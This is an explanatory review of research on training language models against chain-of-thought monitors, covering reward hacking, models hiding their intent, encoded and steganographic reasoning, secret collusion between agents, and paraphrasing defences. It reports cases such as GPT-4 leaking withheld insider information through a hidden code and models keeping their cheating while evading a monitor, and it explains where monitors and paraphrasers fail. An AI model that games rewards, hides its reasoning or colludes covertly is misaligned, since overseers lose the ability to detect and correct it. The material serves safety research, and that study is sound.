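# How training against monitors leads AI models to hide their reasoning and signal covertly

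## Monitors in training and the ways a model can hide

Developers train language models partly by trial and error. The model attempts a task, software scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Some of that behaviour is cheating. To discourage it, a developer can add a monitor and lower the score whenever the monitor flags an attempt. The monitor is a rule, a second model or a small classifier that scores the model's text or internal activity for signs of misbehaviour. Under this penalty, the model may stop cheating, or it may keep cheating but no longer show the signs the monitor detects, which researchers call obfuscation.

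Most of the research studies the reasoning text that current models write before they act, because that text often reveals a plan to cheat. Another concern is that models that learn to get information past a monitor could use the same skill to pass messages to one another.

### How the training works

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, computing each token from all the earlier ones. Its numerical weights determine how likely each possible next token is. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader gives each attempt a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) had a small Llama model write eight attempts at each programming problem. The weight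 updates depended on how far each attempt's reward was above or below the average of its eight.

The model receives a score without an explanation, so training reinforces accidental features of high-scoring outputs along with the intended ones. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recounts a case from OpenAI. The company built a reward to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, but the reward happened to favour outputs that mentioned goblins, and several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning goblins excessively.

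Reasoning models learn through RL to write a chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning text that comes before an answer or an action. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this text as working memory. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading systems, information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers for each token, and it can return to the lower layers only through a written token. A long enough chain of serial steps therefore has to pass through the text. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning even when they could manage without it. If the developer grades only the final answer, nothing directly rewards reasoning that looks good, and models have written things as blunt as "Let's hack".

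That remark is about reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's check without doing what the task was meant to require. In Zhou and Tao's setup, each problem came with one visible test, and the researchers withheld others. A model could pass the visible test by writing code that returned the expected answer without solving the problem. Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what the designer intended. NIST, the US standards agency, applied the same principle to AI evaluations in 2025, counting a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood.

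Developers turn to monitors because asking a model not to cheat does not reliably stop it. Rogero reprints figures from a 2025 test by the evaluator METR, in which the rate of reward hacking was 80% both with the original prompt and with an added request not to cheat. The rate was 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods the task's designer likely intended.

### A monitor that watches and a monitor that grades

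A monitor can be used only to read a model's attempts and pass suspicious ones to a person or a filter, without changing the model's weights. This works fairly well on present models. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that in almost every setting studied, monitoring the chain of thought was substantially more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

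A monitor's score can also be part of the reward. Each update to the weights then also pushes the model towards text that the monitor scores as innocent. Good results from a monitor whose score was kept out of the reward do not guarantee good results once it is included, because they come from a model that was never trained against that monitor.

The line between the two is a little blurred in practice. Korbak and colleagues point out that a developer who uses a monitor that only watches to find loopholes, then patches them and trains again, is also selecting for whatever the monitor missed. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* studied monitors that see only the output, and found that models can come to hide their reasoning even when training doesn't penalize it.

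The general form of a reward with a monitor in it is

*reward = task reward − λ × monitor score*

where λ (lambda) is a weight the developer picks. Take a monitor that gives 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise, and set λ to 0.6, so that a flag costs 0.6. Suppose cheating earns 0.9 on the task, honest work earns 0.4, and the monitor never flags honest work.

| Behaviour | Task reward | Chance of a flag | Average penalty | Average reward |
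|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.40 | 0% | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Open cheating | 0.90 | 95% | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Hidden cheating | 0.90 | 10% | 0.06 | 0.84 |

Without the penalty, open cheating earns 0.9 and honest work earns 0.4. With the penalty, open cheating earns 0.33 while honest work still earns 0.4, which is what the developer wanted. But hidden cheating earns more than twice as much as honest work. A model doesn't even need to hide its cheating well, because cheating earns more than honest work whenever the monitor catches it less than about 83% of the time. Half-hidden cheating that is flagged 60% of the time earns 0.54.

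Raising the penalty has limited benefit. The expected reward for hidden cheating falls to that of honest work only when the penalty weight λ reaches 5, more than eight times its original value. At that weight, a monitor that wrongly flags just 2% of honest attempts lowers the expected reward for honest work to 0.30, below the 0.40 for hidden cheating.

### Which behaviour training reaches

RL can only strengthen what the model sometimes does, so the behaviour with the highest reward does not automatically become dominant. Suppose that at the start 70% of attempts cheat openly, 29% are honest and 1% cheat in a hidden way. The average reward is then about 0.36. Hidden cheating beats that average by far more than honesty does, but honest attempts are 29 times as common. In the simplest version of the algorithm, the total push towards honesty is therefore more than twice as strong as the push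 towards hidden cheating, and honesty grows first. As honesty takes over, the average reward climbs towards 0.40 and honesty's advantage over it shrinks towards zero. Hidden cheating keeps an advantage of about 0.44, so it becomes dominant given enough training.

If hidden cheating starts at one attempt in a billion, though, the run will probably end before the model produces one example. Developers often add a KL penalty, a training term that keeps the model's behaviour close to that of its starting version. This can also keep rare behaviour from becoming more common.

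So the outcome depends on which behaviour is easier to reach, and partly on luck. Zhou and Tao trained models against a monitor that estimates how early in its reasoning a model has settled on its eventual answer. Early commitment is suspicious because the usual cheat in their setup is available from the first line. Three runs differed only in their random seed. The typical attempt in all three ended with a monitor score of zero, so the runs looked the same by that measure, but the share of attempts that cheated was 16% in one run, 88% in another and 94% in the third.

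A model can do all of this without intending to deceive. Zhou and Tao's models never received the monitor's score or identity as input. Some attempts happened to draw a smaller penalty, and training made such attempts more common, much as it had with the goblins. A model could also conceivably know about its monitor and hide on purpose, which Korbak and colleagues list as an open research question, but obfuscation alone isn't evidence that a model is doing so.

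### What a penalty can produce

If the monitor stops flagging the model under the penalty, at least five different things could have happened.

The happy one is reform: the model no longer cheats, so there is nothing to flag.

The reasoning text may instead have become vacuous. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, use this term for a chain of thought that does not contribute to the model's behavior. A model can still cheat with a vacuous chain of thought if the cheat is simple enough to need no written planning.

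Or the model may have internalised its reasoning, so that it still uses the computation that takes place while it writes, but the choice of words no longer matters. Researchers have trained models to maintain their performance while writing only meaningless dots in place of the reasoning.

In encoded reasoning, the words still carry the model's reasoning, but the model substitutes them for words that would be penalized. The text may look strange, and the model does not disguise it as something innocent.

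The last possibility is steganographic reasoning, in which the model carries out a computation inside text that appears to be about something else. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) distinguish this from steganographic messaging, in which the model hides information it already has without computing anything in the hidden format. They note that messaging and encoded reasoning have both emerged in RL experiments against monitors, but that nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model.

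Researchers in this field use terms inconsistently. Skaf and colleagues call "steganographic" what Schulz and colleagues call "encoded", and other papers use the two words interchangeably. The taxonomy in *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* adds further cases, including "dazzling", where the model's text persuades the monitor that bad behaviour is fine.

### Testing whether the words carry the reasoning

Several of these outcomes produce similar-looking reasoning. They differ in whether the model uses the particular words of that reasoning to reach its answer. Researchers can test this by changing the text and checking whether the answer changes.

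Skaf and colleagues showed that a model tracking a coin through a series of flips relied on the substitute symbols it had learned to write for the coin's two sides. When they forced the reasoning to open with a fixed symbol, whether or not it was correct, accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, barely better than guessing. Accuracy stayed at 98% when they forced a neutral opening without a symbol.

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, turned the idea into three general tests: delete the reasoning, reword it, or swap in reasoning of the same length about an unrelated problem. Each test compares the probability of the model's answer before and after the change. For deletion, with *p* the original probability and *q* the probability without the reasoning, the score is

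*(log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)*

The score is about 0.91 if the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and zero if the probability does not change. The expected pattern for each kind of reasoning is as follows.

| Kind of reasoning | Delete it | Reword it | Swap in unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Answer suffers | Little change | Answer suffers |
| Encoded | Answer suffers | Answer suffers | Answer suffers |
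| Internalised | Answer suffers | Little change | Little change |
| Written after the fact | Little change | No firm prediction | No firm prediction |

Vacuous reasoning belongs in the bottom row, since deleting it doesn't reduce performance. Liu and colleagues trained models to show each fault, and the tests mostly gave the expected pattern on them, though the rewording signal tended to fade later in training. Performance may also drop without any of these faults if a model copes badly with a format it has never seen.

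The tests cannot show that a model has stopped cheating, because a model that cheats openly also has healthy reasoning. Showing that requires checking the behaviour itself, as Zhou and Tao did with their held-back tests. The tests also cannot distinguish encoded reasoning from steganographic reasoning, because both break under rewording. The two differ in whether the text looks innocent, which depends on the reader. Schulz and colleagues had a second model rate each text's suspiciousness from 1 to 10 and counted 3 or below as covert.

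Whether text is hidden depends on which monitor reads it, so a different reader could rate the same text differently. A filter that searches for banned words misses synonyms that a person would spot. Some of Zhou and Tao's models got past their monitor by delaying the cheat, which was then clearly visible in the finished code.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, trained one model to use four codewords when reasoning about coin flips, and measured what share of the useful information in its reasoning other models failed to extract. A model that knew none of the codewords missed 92%, compared with 29% for a model that had learned two of them.

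### Messages to oneself and messages to others

In the coin experiments, the same model writes a symbol and uses it a few lines later. Anwar and colleagues describe such reasoning as a model communicating with itself, and extend their account to several agents by making the sender and receiver different models.

Collusion is coordination between two or more agents that serves their rewards or goals against the wishes of their overseers. A model that encodes its own reasoning may be dangerous, but it is not colluding, because no other agent is involved. A hidden message to another agent is collusion only if the two act on it together against their overseers.

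The two cases also differ in how training could produce them. Skaf and colleagues note that RL can teach a single model to write a code and, in parallel, to respond to it. Separate agents have to arrive at a shared code, and each has to benefit from using it.

That obstacle may be smaller for agents built on the same model. When Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher, other models based on GPT-4.1 recovered more of the hidden content than models based on GPT-5 did. They suggest this could be because models in the same family share habits, or because the newer models have stricter guardrails. Agents may not need a code if they can find a covert channel, a way of passing information through messages meant for another purpose. Rogero reports that OpenAI models exploited an internal software-management system for over two months in 2026, at first to pass messages and coordinate.

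## 2016 to 2024: predictions and first experiments

### Codes that agents invent in training

Neural networks that train together can invent a shared code. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Foerster, Assael and colleagues gave a group of agents a common reward, showed each agent only part of the situation, and let them exchange very short messages. One task came from a riddle about prisoners who can communicate only through a light bulb. Each day a warden takes a randomly chosen prisoner to the room with the bulb, and the prisoner can switch it on or off. The prisoner can also declare that everyone has now been in the room. They all go free if the declaration is true and die if it is false.

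With three agents, every training method the researchers tried found the best strategy within 5,000 rounds. The researchers then recorded 1,000 rounds and worked out the agents' code. After the second day, "on" meant that one prisoner had visited before, and "off" meant that two had.

A shared reward and a channel were enough because an agent that knows something useful raises its own reward by passing it on. But communication is hard to start. Until the receiver responds to messages, every message leads to the same average reward, so the sender can't learn which to send. The receiver, in turn, has no reason to respond until the messages mean something. In the four-agent version, agents that learned separately by trial and error did no better than agents with no channel. Agents learned faster when they all used the same weights. This may also apply to language models, since many agents today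 are copies of one model, but the agents in these experiments were small networks that started with no language.

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, got a similar result with photographs. A sender network saw two pictures, knew which was the target, and sent one symbol from a list of 10 or 100. A receiver network then tried to pick the target. Both scored 1 for a correct pick and 0 otherwise. The two networks shared no weights and the symbols had no meaning at the start, yet after 50,000 games the pairs succeeded at least 99% of the time. Some senders did this with only two symbols, which roughly separated living things from everything else.

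These messages would look like arbitrary symbols to a person, but the agents weren't hiding anything. Their reward did not depend on whether people could understand the messages, so they gained nothing from being clear or secretive. When Lazaridou and colleagues had the sender alternate between playing the game and labelling pictures with their ordinary names, the code became partly readable. People who saw the sender's word chose the right picture 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even though most of the pictures showed things the sender had no label for. For example, the sender used "dolphin" for a picture of the sea.

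Researchers were still studying such home-grown languages in 2025, for example in *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), where the agents forage together.

A code becomes hidden only if there is also pressure on the message to look like something else. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) cites an early case from 2017, when Chu and colleagues studied CycleGAN, an image system that learns to turn one kind of picture into another and back again. Training rewarded the system for restoring the original accurately, and it learned to hide details of the original in the converted picture, though nobody had designed it to do so.

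### The prediction that models would think in readable text

Language models are first trained on human text, which makes them more likely to keep using human language. Roger (2023), in *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*, predicted that this would matter for safety. He proposed that the first systems able to automate all cognitive tasks would be built around language models, that these models could not find an effective plan to defeat humanity in a single forward pass (one run through the network's layers), and that they would solve complex tasks by writing English.

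A model can take only a limited number of serial steps without writing anything down. Roger expected this limit, roughly the number of layers, to stay below 2,000 before 2030. Even if only one token in ten is useful, writing 4,000 tokens allows 400 times as many steps. A private language might be more efficient than English, but the model would have to rebuild the circuits it uses to read, write and reason, which Roger thought was probably too hard for RL.

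He was not confident. He gave the three hypotheses together about a 20% chance of being true, assuming such systems arrive before 2030, and listed ways they could fail:

- With enough computing power, RL might build a language of its own after all.
- New architectures might allow many more internal steps, or pass information along without turning it into text.
- A model that was extremely good at hacking or manipulation might not need an elaborate plan.

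Even if the hypotheses held, the text might not be honest. Roger called the thoughts "translucent" because English text can still carry information that people can't read. *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (Ray, 2022) had already suggested that optimisation pressure could lead a model to hide information in its reasoning if this improved its performance. In reply to a commenter, Roger also wrote that training models jointly and letting them generate long, free text makes hidden coordination between them possible.

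The central prediction has held up fairly well so far. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues treated systems that "think" in human language as an opportunity for monitoring, even though those systems had learned their reasoning through RL. The condition about architecture is still a concern. *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs*, a later forum post, warns that developers have an incentive to drop readable text, because words like "the" and "is" use computation without helping to reach the answer.

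### Teaching a model a hidden step

Roger and Greenblatt tested whether a language model could use hidden reasoning. In their task, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to give the political answer a user would like. The user's biography gave only a birth year, an age, and whether the user liked the president elected at that age. The model had to work out who won that election before it could infer the user's politics. When trained to answer immediately, models matched the user's views 54% of the time.

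The researchers then trained models on 2,000 worked examples in which the answer began with one of 18 bland sentences, each standing for a different election year. The opening would look harmless to a reader, but the model could use its choice of sentence to record the intermediate result. These models matched the user's views 80% of the time on average, although in two of the six training runs the model failed to learn the code properly. Models trained to begin with a random choice from the same sentences did no better than those that answered immediately, so the gain came from the information in the choice rather than the extra words.

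Roger and Greenblatt call this encoded reasoning, though it is closer to steganographic reasoning because the text looks innocent. But the model hides only one short step, and it learned the code from demonstrations. The experiment therefore shows that a model can use a code it is given, but not whether a model under pressure would find one on its own.

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that models' answers to maths and logic problems did not depend on the exact phrasing of their reasoning, which was some evidence that models of the time were not hiding information in that phrasing. Reinforcement learning later produced substitute symbols in coin-flip experiments by Skaf and colleagues, but longer hidden calculations proved hard to learn.

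### Paraphrasing as a defence

If a model hides information in its choice of words, a second model can reword the text and destroy the information. Roger and Greenblatt measured how well this works:

1. An encoder answers a question and hides a random string of bits in the answer.
2. A weaker model, which the researchers trust not to understand the code, paraphrases the answer.
3. A decoder tries to recover the bits from the paraphrase.
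4. A separate model judges the quality of the answer before and after, since a code that ruins the answers would not survive training.

They counted how often the whole message came through and converted this into an average number of bits per answer. By their formula, a 30-bit message that survives intact 5% of the time counts as about 1.2 bits. The formula ignores messages that only partly survive, but other ways of estimating the total gave similar results.

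The researchers wrote the encoding schemes themselves, with help from language models, so that the codes would be at least as good as any a model of the time was likely to learn. Several schemes could hide multiple bits per answer without a noticeable loss of quality. Paraphrasing almost always cut the hidden information to below 2 bits per answer, or roughly 3 bits per kilobyte of text. This result assumes that an evaluator also penalises strange-looking answers. Without that penalty, an encoder could disguise its message as an invented acronym, which the paraphraser might keep in case it was a real term.

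Having GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase GPT-4 added about 5% to the price and 50% to the delay. Quality fell only slightly on maths problems, but the paraphrased answers scored 8% lower on general instructions. A weaker paraphraser also can't reliably change some of the stronger model's choices. For example, it may leave two function calls in a program in their original order because it can't tell whether swapping them is safe.

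Three bits can distinguish eight possibilities, which is very little for a long calculation but could be plenty for two agents to coordinate, since a yes or no takes one bit.

In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024), Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues proved that even an ideal paraphraser leaves a channel whose capacity can be as large as the entropy of the meaning, a measure of how many different things the sender could reasonably have said. Suppose an agent can report four finished tasks in any order. The choice among the 24 possible orders could carry up to 4.6 bits, and a paraphraser that preserves the order preserves the message. *Conceptual Steganography* (2026) later showed that codes carried by meaning survived paraphrasing on four recent open-weight models. The 2023 result therefore holds for codes that depend on wording but is too optimistic as a general bound.

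### Secret collusion between agents

Motwani and colleagues define *secret* collusion as collusion in which the agents use steganography to communicate through channels that look innocuous.

Agents have an incentive to collude secretly for the same reason they have one to hide cheating. If collusion helps them with their main goal, and overseers penalise it only when they detect it, secret collusion scores higher than both honest work and open collusion. Motwani and colleagues also rank open collusion below honest work, but that requires the penalty to be larger than the gain. The argument assumes that the agents never get caught, so its practical importance depends on how well they can hide their collusion.

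To measure this, the researchers asked one copy of a model to hide a secret word in a message to another copy. The two shared a paragraph from a recent Wikipedia article that the overseer, also a language model, had not seen. An attempt succeeded if the receiver found the word and the overseer did not. Other tests checked whether two copies could settle on the same code without communicating first, and whether a model could encode and decode text in Base64, a standard format for writing data as text.

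| Model | Secret word gets through | Copies agree on a simple code | Copies agree on a complex code | Base64 works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | No result | No result | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 9% | 6% | 16% | 0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 7% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 16% | 12% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 18% | 12% | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 26% | 56% | 16% | 92% |

The results only partly support Motwani and colleagues' conclusion that these abilities improve with model size. GPT-4, the strongest model overall, did best or joint best on all four tests, with sudden jumps on two of them. But Llama 2 70B was slightly worse at passing the secret word than Llama 2 7B, which has a tenth as many parameters, and agreement on complex codes showed no clear trend. Motwani and colleagues judged that monitoring and ordinary security measures would probably contain the models of the time. By 2026, Anwar and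 colleagues were describing language models as "beginning to show steganographic capabilities", which is broadly consistent with the earlier results.

### What arose without instructions

All the figures in that table come from models following instructions to hide a message or agree on a code. They measure ability and give little evidence of whether a model would do this unprompted.

Motwani and colleagues also ran a test without such an instruction. GPT-4 played a financial adviser that held insider information, had been told not to share it, and knew that an overseer was watching. It refused to give the information to a user. When the prompt also contained a codebook, disguised as news headlines that the overseer supposedly couldn't see, GPT-4 used the code to leak the information. It refused again when the prompt said the overseer could see everything.

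The researchers gave GPT-4 a code and a reason to think it was safe, but didn't tell the model to use it. The model's partner was a human user, and the evidence consists of sample conversations without a measured rate. In a version of the test that did not mention an overseer, GPT-4 leaked the information both with and without the code, so the order not to share it was already a weak restraint. The test shows that a model may use an available hidden channel, but it is not an example of two agents inventing one.

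Motwani and colleagues reported initial work in which models learned encoding schemes through fine-tuning with a reward. According to later papers, Mathew and colleagues (2024) also reported that hidden messaging arose between models under optimisation.

By the end of 2024, nobody had shown that a language model penalised for what its reasoning revealed would keep misbehaving and hide the evidence. Roger and Greenblatt had left studying steganography under RL to future work. Nobody had documented agents in real use setting up a hidden channel and using it to act together against their overseers, either.

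## 2025: penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a frontier model against a monitor of its chain of thought, and the model learned to hide its intent while it kept cheating. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites this study and four later ones as evidence that pressure from a monitor can make a model's chain of thought harder to monitor.

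Schulz and colleagues point out that the OpenAI study did not show the model using the remaining text to compute anything. In *NEST*, Karpov (2026) calls the result "gaslighting", meaning after-the-fact justification that contains no hidden information. The cheats may have been too easy to need written planning.

Reading the chain of thought is most useful against misbehaviour that a model can't carry out without writing down its steps. A model that stops mentioning an easy cheat has not thereby learned to hide a hard one. To hide a hard cheat, it would still have to write out its reasoning, but in words the monitor doesn't flag.

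Skaf and colleagues tested whether training could produce this. Their paper came out in June 2025, two months after McCarthy, Georgiev and colleagues described the early experiments in a forum post, *Can LLMs learn steganographic reasoning via RL* (2025).

### A reward with forbidden words

The researchers gave a small language model problems that it normally solves by writing out the steps, then penalised words it used for those steps, such as "Heads". None of these words was incriminating, and the model was not cheating. The penalised words stood in for whatever words a real monitor might object to.

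For the coin-flip task, the reward was

*reward = task reward − (1 − e^(−kn)) − length penalty*

The task reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *n* is the number of forbidden strings in the reasoning. The constant *k* sets how steeply the penalty rises. Skaf and colleagues set it to 0.075 for coin flips and 0.2 for arithmetic. The length penalty is 2 for any reply of 30 tokens or fewer and 0 otherwise.

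With *k* at 0.075, a reply that is long enough and correct earns the following.

| Forbidden strings | Penalty | Reward if correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The penalty levels off below 1, so among replies that are long enough, a correct answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one, however many forbidden words it contains. Removing the last few forbidden words also raises the reward the most. Going from one to none adds 0.07, about four times as much as going from twenty to nineteen. McCarthy and colleagues chose the formula for both reasons.

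The length penalty stops the model from benefiting by skipping its reasoning. Without it, a model that writes nothing and guesses would name the right side of the coin half the time, for an average task reward of 0.5, which is more than it would earn by reasoning correctly with ten forbidden words. With the penalty, even a correct short guess earns −1, less than any longer reply. The model could still pad its reply with filler and guess, but a working code that avoids the forbidden words earns close to 1.

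### Multiplication, coin flips and stories

In the multiplication task, the model had to break a product into smaller steps, and the researchers banned its ways of writing "multiplied by". It found synonyms. McCarthy and colleagues describe three typical runs:

- They banned only the asterisk, and the model wrote "times".
- They banned seven strings, including "times", and the model switched to a typesetting command for a multiplication dot.
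- They banned about 70 strings, a list they got by asking ChatGPT, and the model used a different character that looks like an asterisk.

In a quick experiment with logic puzzles about invented creatures, the model similarly misspelled a creature's banned name. In all of these runs, the model relied on meanings it already knew, and a person could easily read what it wrote.

The researchers meant the coin-flip task to be harder to get around. The model follows a coin through a series of flips and says which side is up at the end. The researchers banned "Heads", "Tails", "H" and "T", and in the runs that worked the model usually replaced them with other letters. It settled on S and D in several runs, P and D in one, and R and L in another. In one run the model cheated as it had in the multiplication runs, by using characters that look like H and T.

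Some of these letters may not have been arbitrary. A commenter on the post suggested that S and D might stand for "same" and "different". In the run that McCarthy and colleagues examined most closely, the model seems to have used L for tails, R for heads and S when the coin was on the same side as before. Skaf and colleagues conclude that substitution leaves the model's underlying method unchanged. That fits L and R, but a model that writes "same" is tracking the coin slightly differently, by comparing its current side with the previous one.

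The third task tested whether a model that learned to replace penalised names would also replace other names. Skaf and colleagues had another model, GenPRM-7B, answer questions about stories, with a penalty for each banned name it wrote in its reasoning. Over ten random seeds, the model learned to replace the banned names, and it also replaced names that training had never penalised.

So the model had learned something broader than a list of swaps, probably a rule about names in general. Banning some examples can therefore change how a model writes about the whole class, including members the developer never thought to list. The evidence is weaker than for coin flips, because the researchers judged by hand what counted as an encoding. The encoding also spread only from some names to others within one kind of question. Later experiments tested whether hiding carries over to different tasks.

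### Planting a letter

The model appears to rely on the letters S, L and R that it writes, rather than doing the tracking internally. When McCarthy and colleagues planted the first letter themselves, accuracy fell from 98% to little better than guessing. Across 320 samples for each letter, accuracy was 56% with R, 55% with L and 50% with S.

These numbers are about what one would expect if the model always treats the planted letter as correct. If the letter is true in half of the problems, the model gets those right. In the other half, it starts with the coin on the wrong side, carries that error through every later step, and gets the final answer wrong. The average is about 50%, and with 320 samples a score can easily differ from that by five points by chance. McCarthy and colleagues also read some of the outputs, and the model did appear to continue from the planted letter as if it were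 correct.

This is the strongest part of the study, since it shows that the model relied on substitute symbols to reason, though nobody had taught it to use them. But Skaf and colleagues ran the test only on coin flips. For multiplication and stories, the argument that the model reasoned with the substitutes depends on those tasks being hard to do without writing.

### How much help the code needed

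Schulz and colleagues cite this work when they write that encoded reasoning has been shown to "emerge" under training pressures that occur in real pipelines. The word is fair in one sense, because the researchers penalised certain strings and the model learned its own replacements. But they had to arrange the training quite carefully before the model did this.

They introduced the coin-flip penalty in stages:

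1. For the first 10 training steps, only the answer counted, so that the model would learn the task.
2. After step 10, "Heads" and "Tails" cost reward.
3. After step 20, "H" and "T" did too, at nine-tenths of the weight.

The stages were meant to stop the reasoning from collapsing. At the start, the model was wordy and used the banned letters constantly. If the full penalty arrived too early, the model could learn to shorten its reasoning towards nothing and lose the ability to do the task. Under the formula, a correct but wordy solution with twenty forbidden strings earns 0.22, less than the average for a blind guess. A terse solution to a six-flip problem, with one forbidden letter per flip, earns about 0.67. The middle stage pushed the model into this terse style first, so that it then needed to change only a couple of symbols.

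The researchers also kept the model's output unusually random by raising the training term that rewards varied output to twenty times its default strength. In their failed early runs, the model had settled on one fixed way of writing, which left training with no variation to select from. The researchers did not check carefully which of these choices were necessary.

Even then, the model learned to answer correctly and avoid the penalty in only one of the three final coin-flip runs. Three runs are too few to estimate how often this would happen.

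McCarthy and colleagues were surprised by how hard it was to train the model to change what it wrote. Training could stall while the model was writing lines like "Flip 1: H", even though changing a single H to almost any other letter would have raised the reward. One possible reason is that the first change adds little reward, only about 0.05 in the six-flip example, and only if the model still reads its own note correctly. If the new letter confuses the model, the reward falls by far more than that.

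Their other evidence also suggests that the difficulty was in stumbling on a code at all:

- When they suggested a code in the prompt, the model learned to use one quickly and consistently.
- When they mixed ready-made coded solutions into the training data, the model converged faster, and more examples sped it up further.
- Successful runs often showed a long plateau followed by a sharp rise.

The result therefore depends heavily on how much a training run explores, and that differs between a small experiment and a frontier run.

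Skaf and colleagues defend the work as a proof of concept. The staging matters less for that purpose, because a single converged run with a convincing planted-letter test is enough to show that the outcome is possible. McCarthy and colleagues also warn against taking the difficulty as reassurance. Frontier developers train larger models on far more samples, which helps when a useful behaviour is rare, and future algorithms may explore better. Moving from 3 billion to 7 billion parameters made no notable difference in a few quick runs, but frontier models are much larger than either.

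Both points seem right, though limited. The study supports the claim that this can happen but provides very little evidence about how often it would happen in ordinary training.

### A monitor that only matches strings

The monitor in these experiments only searched for listed strings, so the easiest way for a model to avoid the penalty was to write the same thing using other strings.

Developers do use penalties of this kind, though not necessarily for safety. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a production language model whose developers wanted to keep long, hesitant deliberation out of its answers. They reduced the reward for a correct answer in proportion to the number of words like "wait" and "hmm" in it. Near the end of training, the average response to a maths problem contained 0.6 such words, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The difference per thousand characters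 was smaller, at 0.21 compared with 0.75. This implies that the responses were also much shorter, which is some evidence that the model was deliberating less. The word count alone could not show that, because a model that hesitated in other ways would score just as well.

A monitor that understands language should be harder to satisfy. In *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty*, Roger (2025) used one to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems. He rewarded the model for correct answers and for reasoning that Claude 3.5 Haiku rated as not looking like maths or English. He was looking for encoded reasoning of any kind, since the text did not have to look innocent.

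When the rater had simple instructions, the model learned to write a long stretch of gibberish alongside readable reasoning. This output got a good illegibility score, and the readable part still produced the answer. Roger then wrote stricter instructions that told the rater to score the lines that looked most like regular maths. The model never found reasoning that was both illegible and useful under these instructions, even in runs ten times as long as it had needed to fool the rater with simple instructions. The longest runs covered about 4,000 training steps and a billion tokens, and their accuracy never came close to that of very short runs with readable reasoning.

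The coin-flip task only required a model to replace two words, whereas Roger's task, solving varied maths problems, required something closer to a new language. Roger describes the codes models had learned in earlier work as extremely simple, and none was general enough to help with a wide range of maths problems. He is cautious about his negative result because the model was weak and he did not search thoroughly for better training settings. One commenter guessed that the model was between 10 and 1,000 times too small.

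In both experiments, the model found a simple trick against a weak monitor long before anything like a real cipher. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that models may generally rely on the ordinary meaning of words for as long as that gets past the monitor.

They proposed training against a language-model monitor on tasks where the model has to write out its reasoning to succeed, ideally with realistic cheating. The early 2025 studies did not combine these conditions. The OpenAI model cheated, but it may not have needed to write out its reasoning. The coin-flip model did need to, but it had no misbehaviour to conceal.

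### Readable to a person

Skaf and colleagues call what their models learned "steganographic". Karpov objects that steganography requires the hiding itself to be hidden. He calls the coin-flip result ciphered reasoning, in which legible symbols have a shifted meaning that an overseer could uncover by interrogation.

By Karpov's definition, the words of a steganographic text must be necessary for the hidden computation, so that rewording them destroys it. The planted-letter test suggests that the coin-flip letters meet this part of the definition, but nothing disguises the computation. The text is a numbered list of flips with a letter after each, and anyone can see that it tracks a coin. The code is also easy to break. In the example McCarthy and colleagues print, the last letter is R and the answer on the next line is "Heads".

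The argument for using the word more broadly is that whether something is hidden depends on who reads it. Skaf and colleagues define the word relative to a monitor, and their monitor could not detect the substitutes at all. Anwar and colleagues take a similar view, but they measure what a reader without the code misses. By that measure, writing "times" in place of an asterisk hides nothing from anyone who reads English. The letters L and R might hide something from a reader who sees one line, but very little from a reader who sees several examples with their answers.

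Substitution also occurs when there is no monitor to evade. In *Investigating encoded reasoning in LLMs*, a one-week student project, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to keep its reasoning short. It began to shorten people's names in maths problems to single letters, although no one had penalised the names, and did the same on a separate set of general questions. The researchers did not count this as encoded reasoning, because a reader could easily tell which person each letter stood for.

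Both sides accept the same experimental results and disagree mostly about how to use the word. But the looser usage can overstate the coin-flip finding, which is encoded reasoning.

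## Late 2025 to mid-2026: penalising only the answer

The first experiments on penalised reasoning led to advice that developers should reward or penalise only a model's final answer, which is called output supervision. The OpenAI researchers whose model had learned to hide its intent recommended against optimising the chain of thought to look good.

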